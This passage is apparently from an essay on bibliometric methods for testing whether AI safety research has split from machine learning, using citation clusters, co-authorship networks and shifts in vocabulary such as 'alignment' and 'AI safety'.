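The estimates have a margin of 10 percentage points either way. The study gives two different figures for each of the last two clusters, one in its main text and one in its appendix.

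The most-cited papers in these clusters came from ordinary machine learning, computer vision and robotics. In robustness, they were two papers from 2014 and 2015 that introduced adversarial examples, and the clusters had contained almost no papers before then. In interpretability, the most cited was a 2014 paper on visualising what happens inside image-recognition networks. In reward learning, it was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. Two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out someone's goal from their behaviour, ranked next. Stuart Russell co-wrote one of these papers in 2000, sixteen years before he led the new Berkeley centre.

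Toner and Acharya thought reward learning was an awkward fit for the label "AI safety". Much of the work seemed to aim at robots that respond better to individual users, and the researchers doing it may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

### The cluster on AI risk and futures

Toner and Acharya also came across a cluster of 1,268 papers, which they described in an appendix. It mixed philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence with futurism, studies of public opinion and a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of the papers, or about 520, relevant to AI safety.

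Its most-cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence within decades. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came next, then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. "Concrete Problems" restated the older worries as machine learning problems, yet it fell in the same cluster as Bostrom's and Kurzweil's books, not in any of the eight technical clusters.

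This pattern fits a field that entered machine learning from outside better than one that broke away from it. The literature on AI risk formed its own cluster, but fewer than half of the papers in it were about AI, and the leading works were mostly books for general readers. A group that had left machine learning would more likely have a core of machine learning papers. The robustness clusters, however, look like specialisation within machine learning. Researchers noticed that their image classifiers failed in an odd way, and a literature grew up around the problem.

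But the study's design made some of this likely. Step 2 admitted only clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI, so the eight technical clusters were bound to be close to AI research. The risk cluster did not meet that threshold. The study also does not report how often the eight clusters cited one another. If papers on adversarial examples rarely cited papers on reward learning, then "AI safety" was a label for several separate topics in 2022, and it would make little sense to ask whether it had split from machine learning.

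A single map cannot show movement either. The risk cluster might have been drifting towards machine learning, or away from it, for years.

Comparing successive versions of the map does not solve this. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* reports that an August 2021 update added data, introduced a more stable clustering method and renumbered every cluster. The update came before Toner and Acharya published, so their clusters no longer existed in their original form and they had to list the closest matches. In December 2025 CSET rebuilt the map from scratch. The new map has nearly 92,000 clusters, and they do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones, according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*.

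The old method sometimes grouped papers on very different subjects merely because one cited another, so the new clusters combine citations with similarity of wording. This helps readers find research on a topic, but it makes the map less useful for detecting a split, because communities that write about the same things without citing each other will now tend to end up in the same cluster.

The rebuild also formed the clusters using only papers more than 1,000 days old. Papers published after about March 2023, including most of the surge in safety research, were then added to these clusters. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists a cluster called "Security and Safety of Language Models" among the fastest-growing on the map, but its boundaries reflect the literature from around the time of ChatGPT's release. ETO warns that users cannot track its clusters over time.

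### No later study has measured the split

No citation study since 2022 appears to have measured how far AI safety has separated from machine learning over time. Among later studies, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used co-authorship to compare safety with ethics. Silva and Oduro classified abstracts by topic. Azmi and colleagues reported citation metrics for papers that use the phrase "AI safety", without comparing them with other machine learning papers. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social scientists about 200 safety papers, chose co-authorship over citation analysis because co-authorship was easier to interpret.

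Such a study could use the Centre for Science and Technology Studies' *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* (2025), an open dataset that sorts 87 million publications from 2000 to 2024 into clusters by citation. The dataset would need additions, because OpenAlex lacked Anthropic's papers when Strauss and colleagues used it.

### A worked test

Suppose that safety papers make up 1% of a corpus of machine learning papers, and that 35% of the citations they make within the corpus go to other safety papers. If authors chose references at random, 1% would. With p for the observed share and s for safety's share of the corpus, the ratio to chance is

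R = p/s = 0.35/0.01 = 35.

A ratio of 35 does not by itself show that a community is closed, because people who work on protein folding or machine translation also cite their own topic far more than chance would predict.

Published ratios for larger fields aren't a fair comparison, because a field's size limits how high its ratio can go. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that in 2022–2024, natural language processing, general machine learning and computer vision each cited itself about twice as often as chance would predict. A field with a third of the corpus cannot score above 3 even if it cites only itself, while a specialty with 1% can score up to 100.

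An analyst should compare safety with a control specialty that also has about 1% of the corpus and that everyone accepts as part of machine learning, such as graph neural networks. If 33% of that specialty's citations went to itself, its ratio would be 33 and safety's 35 would be unremarkable. If the figure were 10%, safety's ratio would be three and a half times as high as the control's, which would be worth explaining. One control could be unusual, so the analyst should use a dozen or more and see where safety falls among them. The controls should also resemble safety in age and rate of growth.

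The 1% figure for chance also assumes that a safety paper attracts as many citations as any other paper. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, under its broad definition, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. If safety papers are cited 1.75 times as often, they would receive 1.75% of citations by chance, and the ratio would fall from 35 to 20. That correction may go too far, because some of the extra citations come from safety authors, whose citing habits the test is meant to measure. Setting the baseline using only citations from outside the specialty avoids this problem.

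Even at 35%, nearly two-thirds of the citations in this example go to the rest of machine learning. A field that had separated from machine learning would probably not rely on it for most of its references.

### Dating a split

To find when two fields split, an analyst has to repeat the test for each year and count citations in both directions, because the rates often differ. *How Does Research Evolve?* found that computer vision papers cited general machine learning slightly more than chance would predict (1.12), but machine learning papers cited vision much less (0.65). An analyst who looked only at citations from machine learning papers would conclude that vision was fairly isolated.

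The three paths should produce different trends in how often machine learning authors cite safety papers. After secession, these citations should fall behind safety's share of the literature. Under import, they should start near zero and rise as researchers take up the outsiders' problem. Under specialisation, they should roughly keep pace with the specialty's growth.

Growth in the field makes the trend harder to interpret. Suppose safety's share of the corpus rises from 1% to 4%, about what happened at the three conferences between 2022 and 2024, and the share of safety papers' citations that go to safety papers rises from 35% to 50%. The increase in that share suggests separation, but its ratio to the share expected by chance falls from 35 to 12.5, which suggests integration.

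A better measure is the authors' preference, w: how many times likelier they are to cite a given safety paper than a given paper from elsewhere in the corpus. It is related to the observed share by

p = ws / (ws + 1 − s).

In the early year, w, which measures how strongly safety authors prefer to cite safety papers, is about 53. If w had stayed at 53 while safety quadrupled its share, 69% of safety's citations would have gone to other safety papers. The observed figure was 50%, which implies that w fell to 24. Safety authors cited their own literature more because there was far more of it, even though their preference for it had more than halved.

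The controls need to be analyzed the same way, because citing habits are changing throughout AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 conferences and found that five AI subfields became less self-contained between 2000 and 2024. A modest fall in safety papers' tendency to cite each other might be part of that wider trend.

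*Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) is a useful model for comparing citations in both directions over time. It divided neuroscience publications into those that involved AI and those that did not. For each year, it compared which disciplines the two groups cited and which disciplines cited them. The similarity was very low from 1970 to 1987 and increased later.

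The best example of a split that can be dated also comes from neuroscience. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2010), in *Mapping Change in Large Networks*, clustered about 7,000 journals by their citations for each year from 1997 to 2007. To test the results, they made 1,000 copies of each year's network with small random changes to the number of citations between journals, and clustered every copy. They called a journal's place in a cluster significant if it held in at least 95% of the copies. In 2001, 102 neuroscience journals were placed in molecular and cell biology, and 84 of those assignments were significant. By 2003, only five of the 102 were. In 2005, neuroscience appeared as a separate discipline. In 2006, the map returned to something like the 2003 pattern, and in 2007 neuroscience was separate again.

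The split first appears in the 2005 data but is absent in 2006, so a range of years is more accurate than a single date. The range for AI safety would be even wider, because the three conferences accepted so few safety papers in 2019 that one or two unusual reference lists could change that year's result.

### Where citation data mislead

Forum posts are the largest gap in the citation databases. If a safety paper cites 35 safety papers, 65 other papers and 15 forum posts about safety, a database records 35% of its citations as going to safety work. The true figure is 50 out of 115, or 43%. The databases also omit the posts' own references. They therefore understate both the size of the safety literature and the share of its citations that go to other safety work, and the error is greatest for the years and subjects in which researchers relied most on forums.

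Papers take time to collect citations, so machine learning authors will always appear to neglect the newest safety papers. Comparing papers of the same age fixes this, but it doesn't correct for AI researchers' increasing tendency to cite new work. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found that the share of citations in AI fields that went to old papers fell by 75% on average between 2013 and 2022. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of the citations in papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, went to papers less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on metrics for evaluating generated text. If safety papers stop citing the machine learning classics of 2015, they may just be following this wider trend rather than separating from machine learning.

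The set of papers that count as safety research can also change. *A genealogy of AI safety*, another LessWrong post, counted preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The number rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop became standard practice. If an analyst stops classifying such papers as safety research, every citation to them counts as a citation to mainstream machine learning, and safety looks better integrated even though no reference list has changed.

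Some citations are ceremonial, meaning that authors include them out of custom and make little use of the work. Toner and Acharya suspected that many papers cited *Mind Children* only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find abstract reasoning easier than perception or movement. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to a comment on *What holds AI safety together*, and some of those are probably brief mentions in an opening paragraph. A machine learning author's brief mention of safety work counts as much as a safety author's detailed use of a method, so ceremonial citations can make the two groups look closer than they are.

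Analysts can give more weight to works that a paper mentions several times, as some citation indexes do when they label a citation "highly influential". Software can also classify the purpose of each citation, with mixed success. When three annotators checked a sample of the links in *How Does Research Evolve?*, at least two agreed with 87% of the "direct extension" labels but only 63% of the "dispute" labels. Phrases such as "unlike previous work" often introduced a difference in method rather than a disagreement.

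Resolution remains a problem for any test based on clusters, as the five invented papers showed. An analyst can repeat the clustering at many resolution settings, report the range over which safety stays separate from machine learning, and do the same for each control specialty. If safety separates only at settings that also separate graph neural networks, it is behaving like any other specialty. Ratios calculated from a fixed list of safety papers don't need a resolution setting, but they depend entirely on who drew up the list.

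## Reading co-authorship networks

Co-authorship is stronger evidence than citation that two researchers belong to the same community, because a joint paper usually takes months of work and a citation takes only a line in a reference list. It is weaker evidence about the exchange of ideas, since people can read and cite each other for years without writing anything together.

In a co-authorship network, a paper with n authors adds n(n − 1)/2 links, one for each pair of authors. That is 6 for a team of four and 4,950 for a team of 100. A few papers with very long author lists can therefore dominate a network.

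### Measuring a small network

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write about AI safety, and Dev, Eva and Finn write about AI ethics. Within each trio, every pair has written a paper together. Chloe has also written one with Dev, so the network has seven links.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Six of the seven links do, so homophily is 86%.

The shortest path between two people is the chain with the fewest links connecting them. Ana's shortest path to Eva has three links and goes through Chloe and Dev.

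Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Chloe lies on six such paths, because Ana and Ben each need her to reach the three ethics authors. Dev also lies on six, and the other four lie on none. If Chloe left, the two groups would lose their only connection.

To interpret a homophily of 86%, we need to compare it with what chance would produce, using a randomised version of the network called a null model. One common kind, label shuffling, keeps the links and reassigns the group labels at random. There are 20 ways to choose three safety authors from six people, and the average homophily across them is 40%. Two of the 20 reach 86%, so random labelling would give the observed result 10% of the time. Another kind, degree-preserving rewiring, keeps each person's number of links but changes whom they connect to. Analysts use it to check whether a pattern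 arises only because some people have many co-authors.

### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller applied these measures in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI in general, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in the ethics, fairness or security of AI. The 6,442 papers that passed the filters had 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller then dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564.

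Homophily among these authors was 83.1%, far above the level in either null model. Safety–ethics pairs were also less likely to be connected within five steps than when the labels were random (16.9% versus 21.5%). Roytburg and Miller concluded that a "schism" divides safety from ethics.

The study cannot measure any gap between AI safety and machine learning, because its filters removed 94% of the papers, including any that safety researchers co-wrote on other machine learning topics. A researcher with two safety papers and twenty papers on image recognition appears in the network only through the two safety papers.

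Because the network pools six years of papers, it also cannot show whether the two camps were moving apart or together.

### Half of the authors were mixed

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its keywords. A paper scored 1 if all its matches came from the safety list and 0 if they all came from the ethics list. They scored each author the same way, across all of that person's papers. They called authors who scored exactly 1 or 0 "pure" and everyone in between "mixed".

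The network's 4,564 authors had all published more than once. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety authors, 1,003 were pure ethics authors and 2,328 (51%) were mixed, meaning they had matched both lists.

This makes the homophily figure puzzling. Pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers, and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. Homophily among pure authors is therefore 100% by definition, and any collaboration between safety and ethics must involve a mixed author.

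The study's other percentages help to show what happened. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors. Of the links that involve an ethics author, 68.2% join two ethics authors. For every link between the camps, there must then be 2.77 links within safety (0.735/0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682/0.318). If there are only two camps, overall homophily is

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831,

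which is exactly the published 83.1%. The mixed authors must therefore have gone into one camp or the other, perhaps according to which list matched more of their keywords. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they did this. They describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right if half the authors had published on both.

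Even so, 83.1% is well above the homophily of roughly 50% that random pairing would give. Based on the same ratios, safety authors held about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors 45%, and 0.55² + 0.45² is about 0.5.

But part of the excess comes from the method, because the same papers determine both which authors are linked and how each author is labeled. Suppose that safety and ethics papers are equally common, and that two authors have three papers each, one of them shared. Each author is labeled by the subject of most of their papers. If each paper's subject is random, an author's label matches the subject of the shared paper three times out of four. The two authors therefore have the same label 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though neither has a preference about whom to work with. Authors who share more of their papers would match even more often. Shuffling the authors' labels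 removes this effect from the null model but leaves it in the real network. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels from them.

The keywords also introduce errors. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in all kinds of machine learning papers. The two lists also overlap, since the ethics list includes "transparency" and the safety list includes "AI transparency". In a trial on 225 papers, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. A language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the keyword counts. One stray keyword could change an author's label from pure to mixed, so the 51% is also uncertain.

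### Steps and bridges between the camps

The figures on reachability fit poorly with two compact camps.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Safety authors were better connected, both to each other and to outsiders, so within five steps an ethics author was more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety author than another ethics author. The same was true at seven steps, although the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average within-camp pair was no longer statistically significant.

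The comparison with 21.5% probably also exaggerates the gap. Shuffling labels gives every kind of pair the same expected value, the average over all pairs in the network. If the table covers only the pure authors, their average at five steps is 18.6%. The 21.5% figure is most likely higher because the shuffled network included the mixed authors, who tend to have published more and so have more co-authors. The shortfall for safety–ethics pairs is 1.7 percentage points when measured against 18.6%, compared with 4.6 against 21.5%.

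Roytburg and Miller also argued that the links between the two camps depend on a few well-connected people. They calculated what share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors ran through the top 1% or 5% of authors, then repeated the calculation after removing the authors with the most co-authors.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired links | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired links |
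|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of researchers were on 58.0% of the paths between the safety and ethics camps, compared with 52.9% when the camp labels were random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the division between safety and ethics. A small number of hubs connect the network, and they would be on most of the paths between any two groups drawn from it.

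Roytburg and Miller present the fall to zero after 100 removals as evidence of extreme fragility, but the figure is also zero in both null models. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes all of them, and no path can then run through them. Other paths between the camps may remain. To test for fragility, an analyst would count how many safety–ethics pairs could still reach each other after the removals, and compare the loss with the loss in a null model.

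The paper also describes a drop that "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but for the top 5%, the real network fell the least. It lost 37 percentage points after 200 removals, compared with 39 for the shuffled network and 59 for the rewired one.

The published version appeared in July 2026. Its abstract drops a sentence from December saying that removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation". The abstract still attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, although the table counts authors. The paper now links to the code and data, so other researchers can see how the mixed authors were sorted.

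### Are there two camps at all?

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their corpus begins in 2020 and omits journals, company reports and preprints, and that its core network may not represent newcomers because it covers only 22% of the authors. They also accept that dividing the papers differently could change the numbers, and that people who never write together may still read each other's work.

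The choice of conferences also affects how large the divide appears. Two of the specialised conferences, FAccT and AIES, are mainly about ethics and supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, or 21%. They attract lawyers and social scientists, who may have few chances to write with machine learning researchers on any subject. Repeating the analysis without these two conferences would show how much of the divide they account for.

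A more basic objection is that "safety" and "ethics" may be the wrong categories. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) that the two camps are stereotypes, and that they overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people. Researchers also differ over whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy. A person's opinion on one of these questions does not determine their opinion on the others.

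Bristow and colleagues accept that the communities behind the stereotypes have different academic roots and have often had little contact, which is consistent with high homophily. But homophily can't show how many groups there are. If ten safety laboratories and ten ethics laboratories never worked with one another, homophily would be 100%, but there would be twenty separate groups rather than a safety community and an ethics community. The low reachability among ethics authors suggests that ethics research may be fragmented in a similar way.

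An analyst could test the two-camp model by having software divide the network without using the labels, based on the same modularity score that finds citation clusters. Two large groups that matched the labels would support the model, but if the software found fifteen groups organised around universities or technical topics, the labels would not reflect the real structure.

### A network of 200 safety papers

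In a LessWrong post, Anna Thieser and a fellow PhD student at Columbia University presented a network of AI safety research based on 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon.

Each link has a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper, to limit the influence of papers with long author lists. A link from a two-author paper counts as 1, and a link from a ten-author paper counts as one third.

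More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected component. Academic and company researchers formed distinct clusters within it. A small group of people with more than one affiliation, many of whom had changed employers mid-career, connected these clusters. This group made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the quarter of authors with the highest betweenness.

In a second network, the points were institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced the most papers, but they ranked far below leading universities on eigenvector centrality, which scores an institution higher when it has links to well-connected institutions. Papers written entirely by a company's own staff do not raise its score, however influential they are.

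The students also calculated assortativity, which is 1 when institutions collaborate only with their own type and about 0 when type makes no difference, and got 0.087. Because the network had distinct clusters but also frequent collaboration across types, they concluded that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone", where companies, universities and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

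Readers of the post questioned the corpus. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar training programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. The students agreed that this might distort the result and said they would check for it.

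Another reader objected that the selection rule in effect picked whatever a few well-known people and websites treat as canonical. Thieser answered that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which other people or institutions would balance it. The students had avoided selecting by keyword because they feared it would distort the results in such a fragmented field, but planned to repeat the analysis with a larger and less selective corpus.

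That check matters most for the 95% figure. The students found some papers by searching for the work of prominent researchers, and papers found this way are likely to share authors. The 200 papers also average at least nine authors each, so a few shared names can join large groups of people. A network built from a random sample of safety papers might split into many more separate groups.

The trading-zone interpretation needs a comparison case too. Researchers at companies and universities also write papers together in other parts of AI, so an assortativity near zero might be normal there. The students said they wanted one, and were considering research on AI capabilities or a different technology with close ties to industry, such as blockchain.

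### When a network becomes a field

In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings to maturity and were the first to use the giant component as a general test of field formation. The test is used alongside the formula E = aN^α, which relates the number of links to the number of authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser tracked fields by number of authors instead of by year because fields grow at very different speeds. This is a sensible choice for AI safety too, because the field grew suddenly after 2022.

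Two observations are enough for a rough estimate:

α = log(E₂/E₁) / log(N₂/N₁).

Suppose a field grows from 100 authors with 150 links to 1,000 authors with 3,000 links. Links have increased 20-fold and authors 10-fold, so α = log 20 / log 10 = 1.30. The average author's number of co-authors has doubled from 3 to 6. An exponent of 1.30 is near the top of the range Bettencourt and Kaiser found, from 1.05 for H5N1 influenza to 1.38 for cosmological inflation.

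Fields do not all form at the same average number of co-authors. When the giant component appeared, the average author had 1.65 co-authors in cosmological inflation and 4.01 in carbon nanotube research. If the field in the example behaved like the nine that Bettencourt and Kaiser studied, its giant component would therefore probably appear by the time it had 1,000 authors.

α can exceed 1 even if no large connected component appears. Twenty-five separate teams of four have 100 authors and 150 links, while 143 separate teams of seven have about 1,000 authors and 3,000 links. These totals match the earlier example, so α is again 1.30, but no team has worked with another. α is above 1 only because the teams grew. The same could happen in AI safety, where many influential papers come from companies that list dozens of authors. Analysts should therefore always report the size of the largest component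 along with α.

Real fields can also have a high exponent without a giant component. In *Scale-Free Identity*, Lietz (2016) studied 25,760 papers about social networks published between 1916 and 2012, and divided them into five subfields. The exponents were all above 1, ranging from 1.18 to 1.31, but economic sociology, social network analysis and web science had no giant component. These results are not exactly comparable with Bettencourt and Kaiser's, because Lietz calculated the exponents from separate yearly networks and Bettencourt and Kaiser used running totals.

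The exponents also varied by period. For economic sociology, α was 1.18 over the whole century but 1.41 after 1998. For social network analysis, it fell to about 1 after 1998. Fitting a single exponent for AI safety from 2015 to 2026 could miss a similar change around the release of ChatGPT.

Economic sociology had the smallest teams of the five subfields, but its authors cited an unusually concentrated set of works. Researchers can therefore form a community around shared reading even if they seldom write together. The same may be true of the more theoretical parts of AI safety, such as agent foundations, where a co-authorship network could miss a community that would appear in a citation network.

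### How general the pattern is

*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* covers 189,000 preprints in condensed matter physics. Software sorted them into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without using the authors' names. In 22 topics, separate groups of co-authors joined into a loose, tree-like giant component that then became dense. Another 17 topics reached only the tree-like stage, and nine showed little or no sign of a giant component.

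The average path length rises in the first of the two later stages, as new groups join the edges of the component, and falls in the second, once people from distant groups begin to write together. An analyst could use this to tell whether AI safety is a chain of loosely connected teams or a community whose members mix widely.

As a null model, the study drew thousands of papers at random from the whole collection and built networks from them. These networks developed very differently from those of the real topics, so the giant components were not just a result of collecting many papers. For AI safety, the equivalent would be random samples of machine learning papers, matched to the safety papers in number and year. If their authors became connected as quickly as safety authors, a giant component in AI safety would mean little.

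Ten topics, mostly experimental ones, formed large components only when the analysis switched to Web of Science, which covers experimental work better. A database that lacks company reports could similarly make AI safety look fragmented.

Most studies keep a link forever once two people have written a paper together, but this choice also affects the results. When links expired after two years without a new joint paper, giant components formed much more slowly or not at all. Some topics, including quantum computing, changed little with a limit of five or ten years, which suggests that their researchers kept renewing their collaborations. AI safety is so young that a ten-year limit would remove few links, so a limit of two or five years would be more informative.

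### When the data begin

A giant component can also appear to grow because of when the data begin. In *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, Barabási, Jeong and colleagues mapped papers in mathematics and neuroscience from 1991 to 1998. The largest component grew quickly at first, and in neuroscience it soon levelled off at about 90% of authors. But neuroscientists had been writing together for decades, and two people who had published a joint paper in 1989 were unconnected in the data until a later paper linked them. The researchers concluded that the growth mainly came from the data gradually capturing a component that already existed, and that in most fields nearly all collaborating authors belong to one component from very early on.

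This conflicts with Bettencourt and Kaiser, who traced their fields from much nearer the beginning and saw separate groups join. The ages of the fields partly explain the difference. Mathematics and neuroscience were old by 1991, while several of Bettencourt and Kaiser's fields were new when their data started. For AI safety, the risk depends on the corpus. Data that begin in 2020 leave out collaborations from the years around "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so some growth that had already happened will look new.

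An analyst can test for this by repeating the analysis with different starting years, such as 2010, 2015 and 2020. If the component always grows fastest in the first few years of the data, the starting date is probably the cause. If it grows fastest around 2023 each time, the change is more likely to be real.

Matching authors by name also introduces errors. Barabási and colleagues identified people by surname and initials, which merges people who share both. They noted that this mainly affects Chinese and Japanese authors. A merged person seems to work with several unrelated teams and so becomes a false bridge with high betweenness. Using full names reduces these errors but splits people who sign their papers in different ways. Because a few bridges can account for most of the paths between groups, an analyst should check by hand that the authors with the highest betweenness are each a single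 person.

### Cohesion is not separation

A subfield can pass these tests without leaving its parent field, as carbon nanotube research did. Suppose 1,000 safety authors have 3,000 links among themselves. If they also have 9,000 links to other machine learning researchers, 25% of their links stay within safety. If they have only 300 outside links, 91% stay within safety. The exponent and the giant component would be the same in both cases, because neither measure uses the outside links.

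Neither AI safety network described here contains these links, because Roytburg and Miller removed papers that were not about safety or ethics, and Thieser and her colleague collected only safety papers. Measuring separation would require all the papers at the general conferences, including papers on other topics by everyone who has written about safety.

The analyst could then calculate, for each year, the share of safety authors' co-authorship links that are with people outside safety. If the field formed by secession, this share should fall as authors give up their old collaborations. If it formed by import, the share should start low and rise as outsiders find partners in machine learning. If it formed by specialisation, the share should be similar to that in control specialties of the same size, age and team size.

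As with citations, growth and new authors can each lower the outside share even if nobody has left machine learning. Calculating the share separately for authors who had already published in machine learning would remove the effect of new authors. A null model with the labels shuffled within each year would then show how much of any remaining fall comes from growth.

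## Following changes in vocabulary

A shared vocabulary is one of the four marks of a field, and people can share one without ever writing papers together. Word counts are easy to produce but hard to interpret. The number of papers that mention "alignment" can rise because more people study the problem, because people already studying it have started calling it that, or because people working on something else have borrowed the word.

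### The field's names

| Name | Earliest documented use in AI | Uptake in machine learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 2001 | Never common |
| Value alignment | 2002 | From 2016 |
| AI safety | 2011 | From 2016 |
| AI alignment | 2014 ("aligned"), about 2016 (the full phrase) | From 2018 |
| Superalignment | 2023 | By 2024 |
| AI security | No agreed date | Unclear |

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, defined "Friendly AI" in 2001 as the study of how to make AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) lists other labels for work on applying ethics to machines, including "machine ethics", "computer ethics", "robot ethics" and "machine morals".

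The term "value alignment" comes from closer to the mainstream. In 2002 AAAI, the association behind the conference of that name, held a symposium whose contents list, AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, includes papers on safe reinforcement learning and on a car that adapts to its driver. Another paper there, *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002), treated the user of a machine like an employer who must delegate work to someone with different values, and proved that the conditions needed for trust can always be created. It received little attention, with 18 citations according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*.

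The same comment traces the current name to an essay that Stuart Russell published in November 2014. A month later, a MIRI research agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. Accounts differ on who coined the term. In another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested it to the institute in 2014. Another participant asked Russell at an event, and he denied having coined it. Both accounts could be true if Russell passed on a word he had heard elsewhere. Bensinger added that MIRI dropped "value" from the name so that people would not think learning human values was the whole problem.

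*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the full phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and its adoption by academic and company researchers to around 2018. "Value alignment" reached machine learning slightly earlier, through a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works out a person's goals while helping them. By 2021 "value alignment" was in the title of an ICML paper, *Value alignment verification*.

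In *Heading off catastrophe*, the University of Louisville credits Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist it employs, with coining "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation (2025) does the same in *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”*, pointing to a 2011 paper whose title begins "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". Both were celebrating Yampolskiy, so it is safer to conclude only that the name existed by 2011. In *Alignment and safety, part one*, a former research director at the British government's AI safety institute writes that people worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable. The name also covered ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in 2016.

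The term "superalignment" became widely known in July 2023, when OpenAI gave the name to a new team. It means aligning AI systems much smarter than people, which today's methods may fail to do. *'AI safety' tag*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2024 paper with "Super(ficial)-Alignment" in its title.

"AI security" is harder to date because computer scientists already used "security" for protection against attackers. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, distinguished cybersecurity, which tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, from AI safety, which has to prevent every one. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Alignment and safety, part one* links such rebranding to American politics, where opponents had come to associate "AI safety" with "wokeness".

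### Three kinds of drift

Three kinds of vocabulary change leave different traces in publication records. Researchers may adopt a new word for an existing topic (renaming) or start using an existing word for a different topic (reuse). People outside the field that introduced a word may also start using it (spread).

| Kind of drift | Papers using the word | Papers on the topic | Authors using the word |
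|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Increase | Little change | Mostly the people who already studied the topic |
| Reuse | May not change | The new topic grows | Old and new authors, with different words around the term |
| Spread | Increase | May also increase | Many people with no earlier papers in the field |

MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "alignment", and Paul Christiano renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" between 2016 and 2018. A search for "alignment" would therefore make the field appear to begin in the mid-2010s, although MIRI's work on the problem is much older.

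*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in research on language processing, "alignment" traditionally meant linking corresponding items, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation. The word now more often means making a model's output match what people expect. A keyword search that ignores context will count translation papers as AI safety research.

The spread of terms has had the largest effect on vocabulary. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, most AI researchers ignored the alignment problem until OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, which quickly made it a practical problem. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, because it had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Developers fixed this with preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback.

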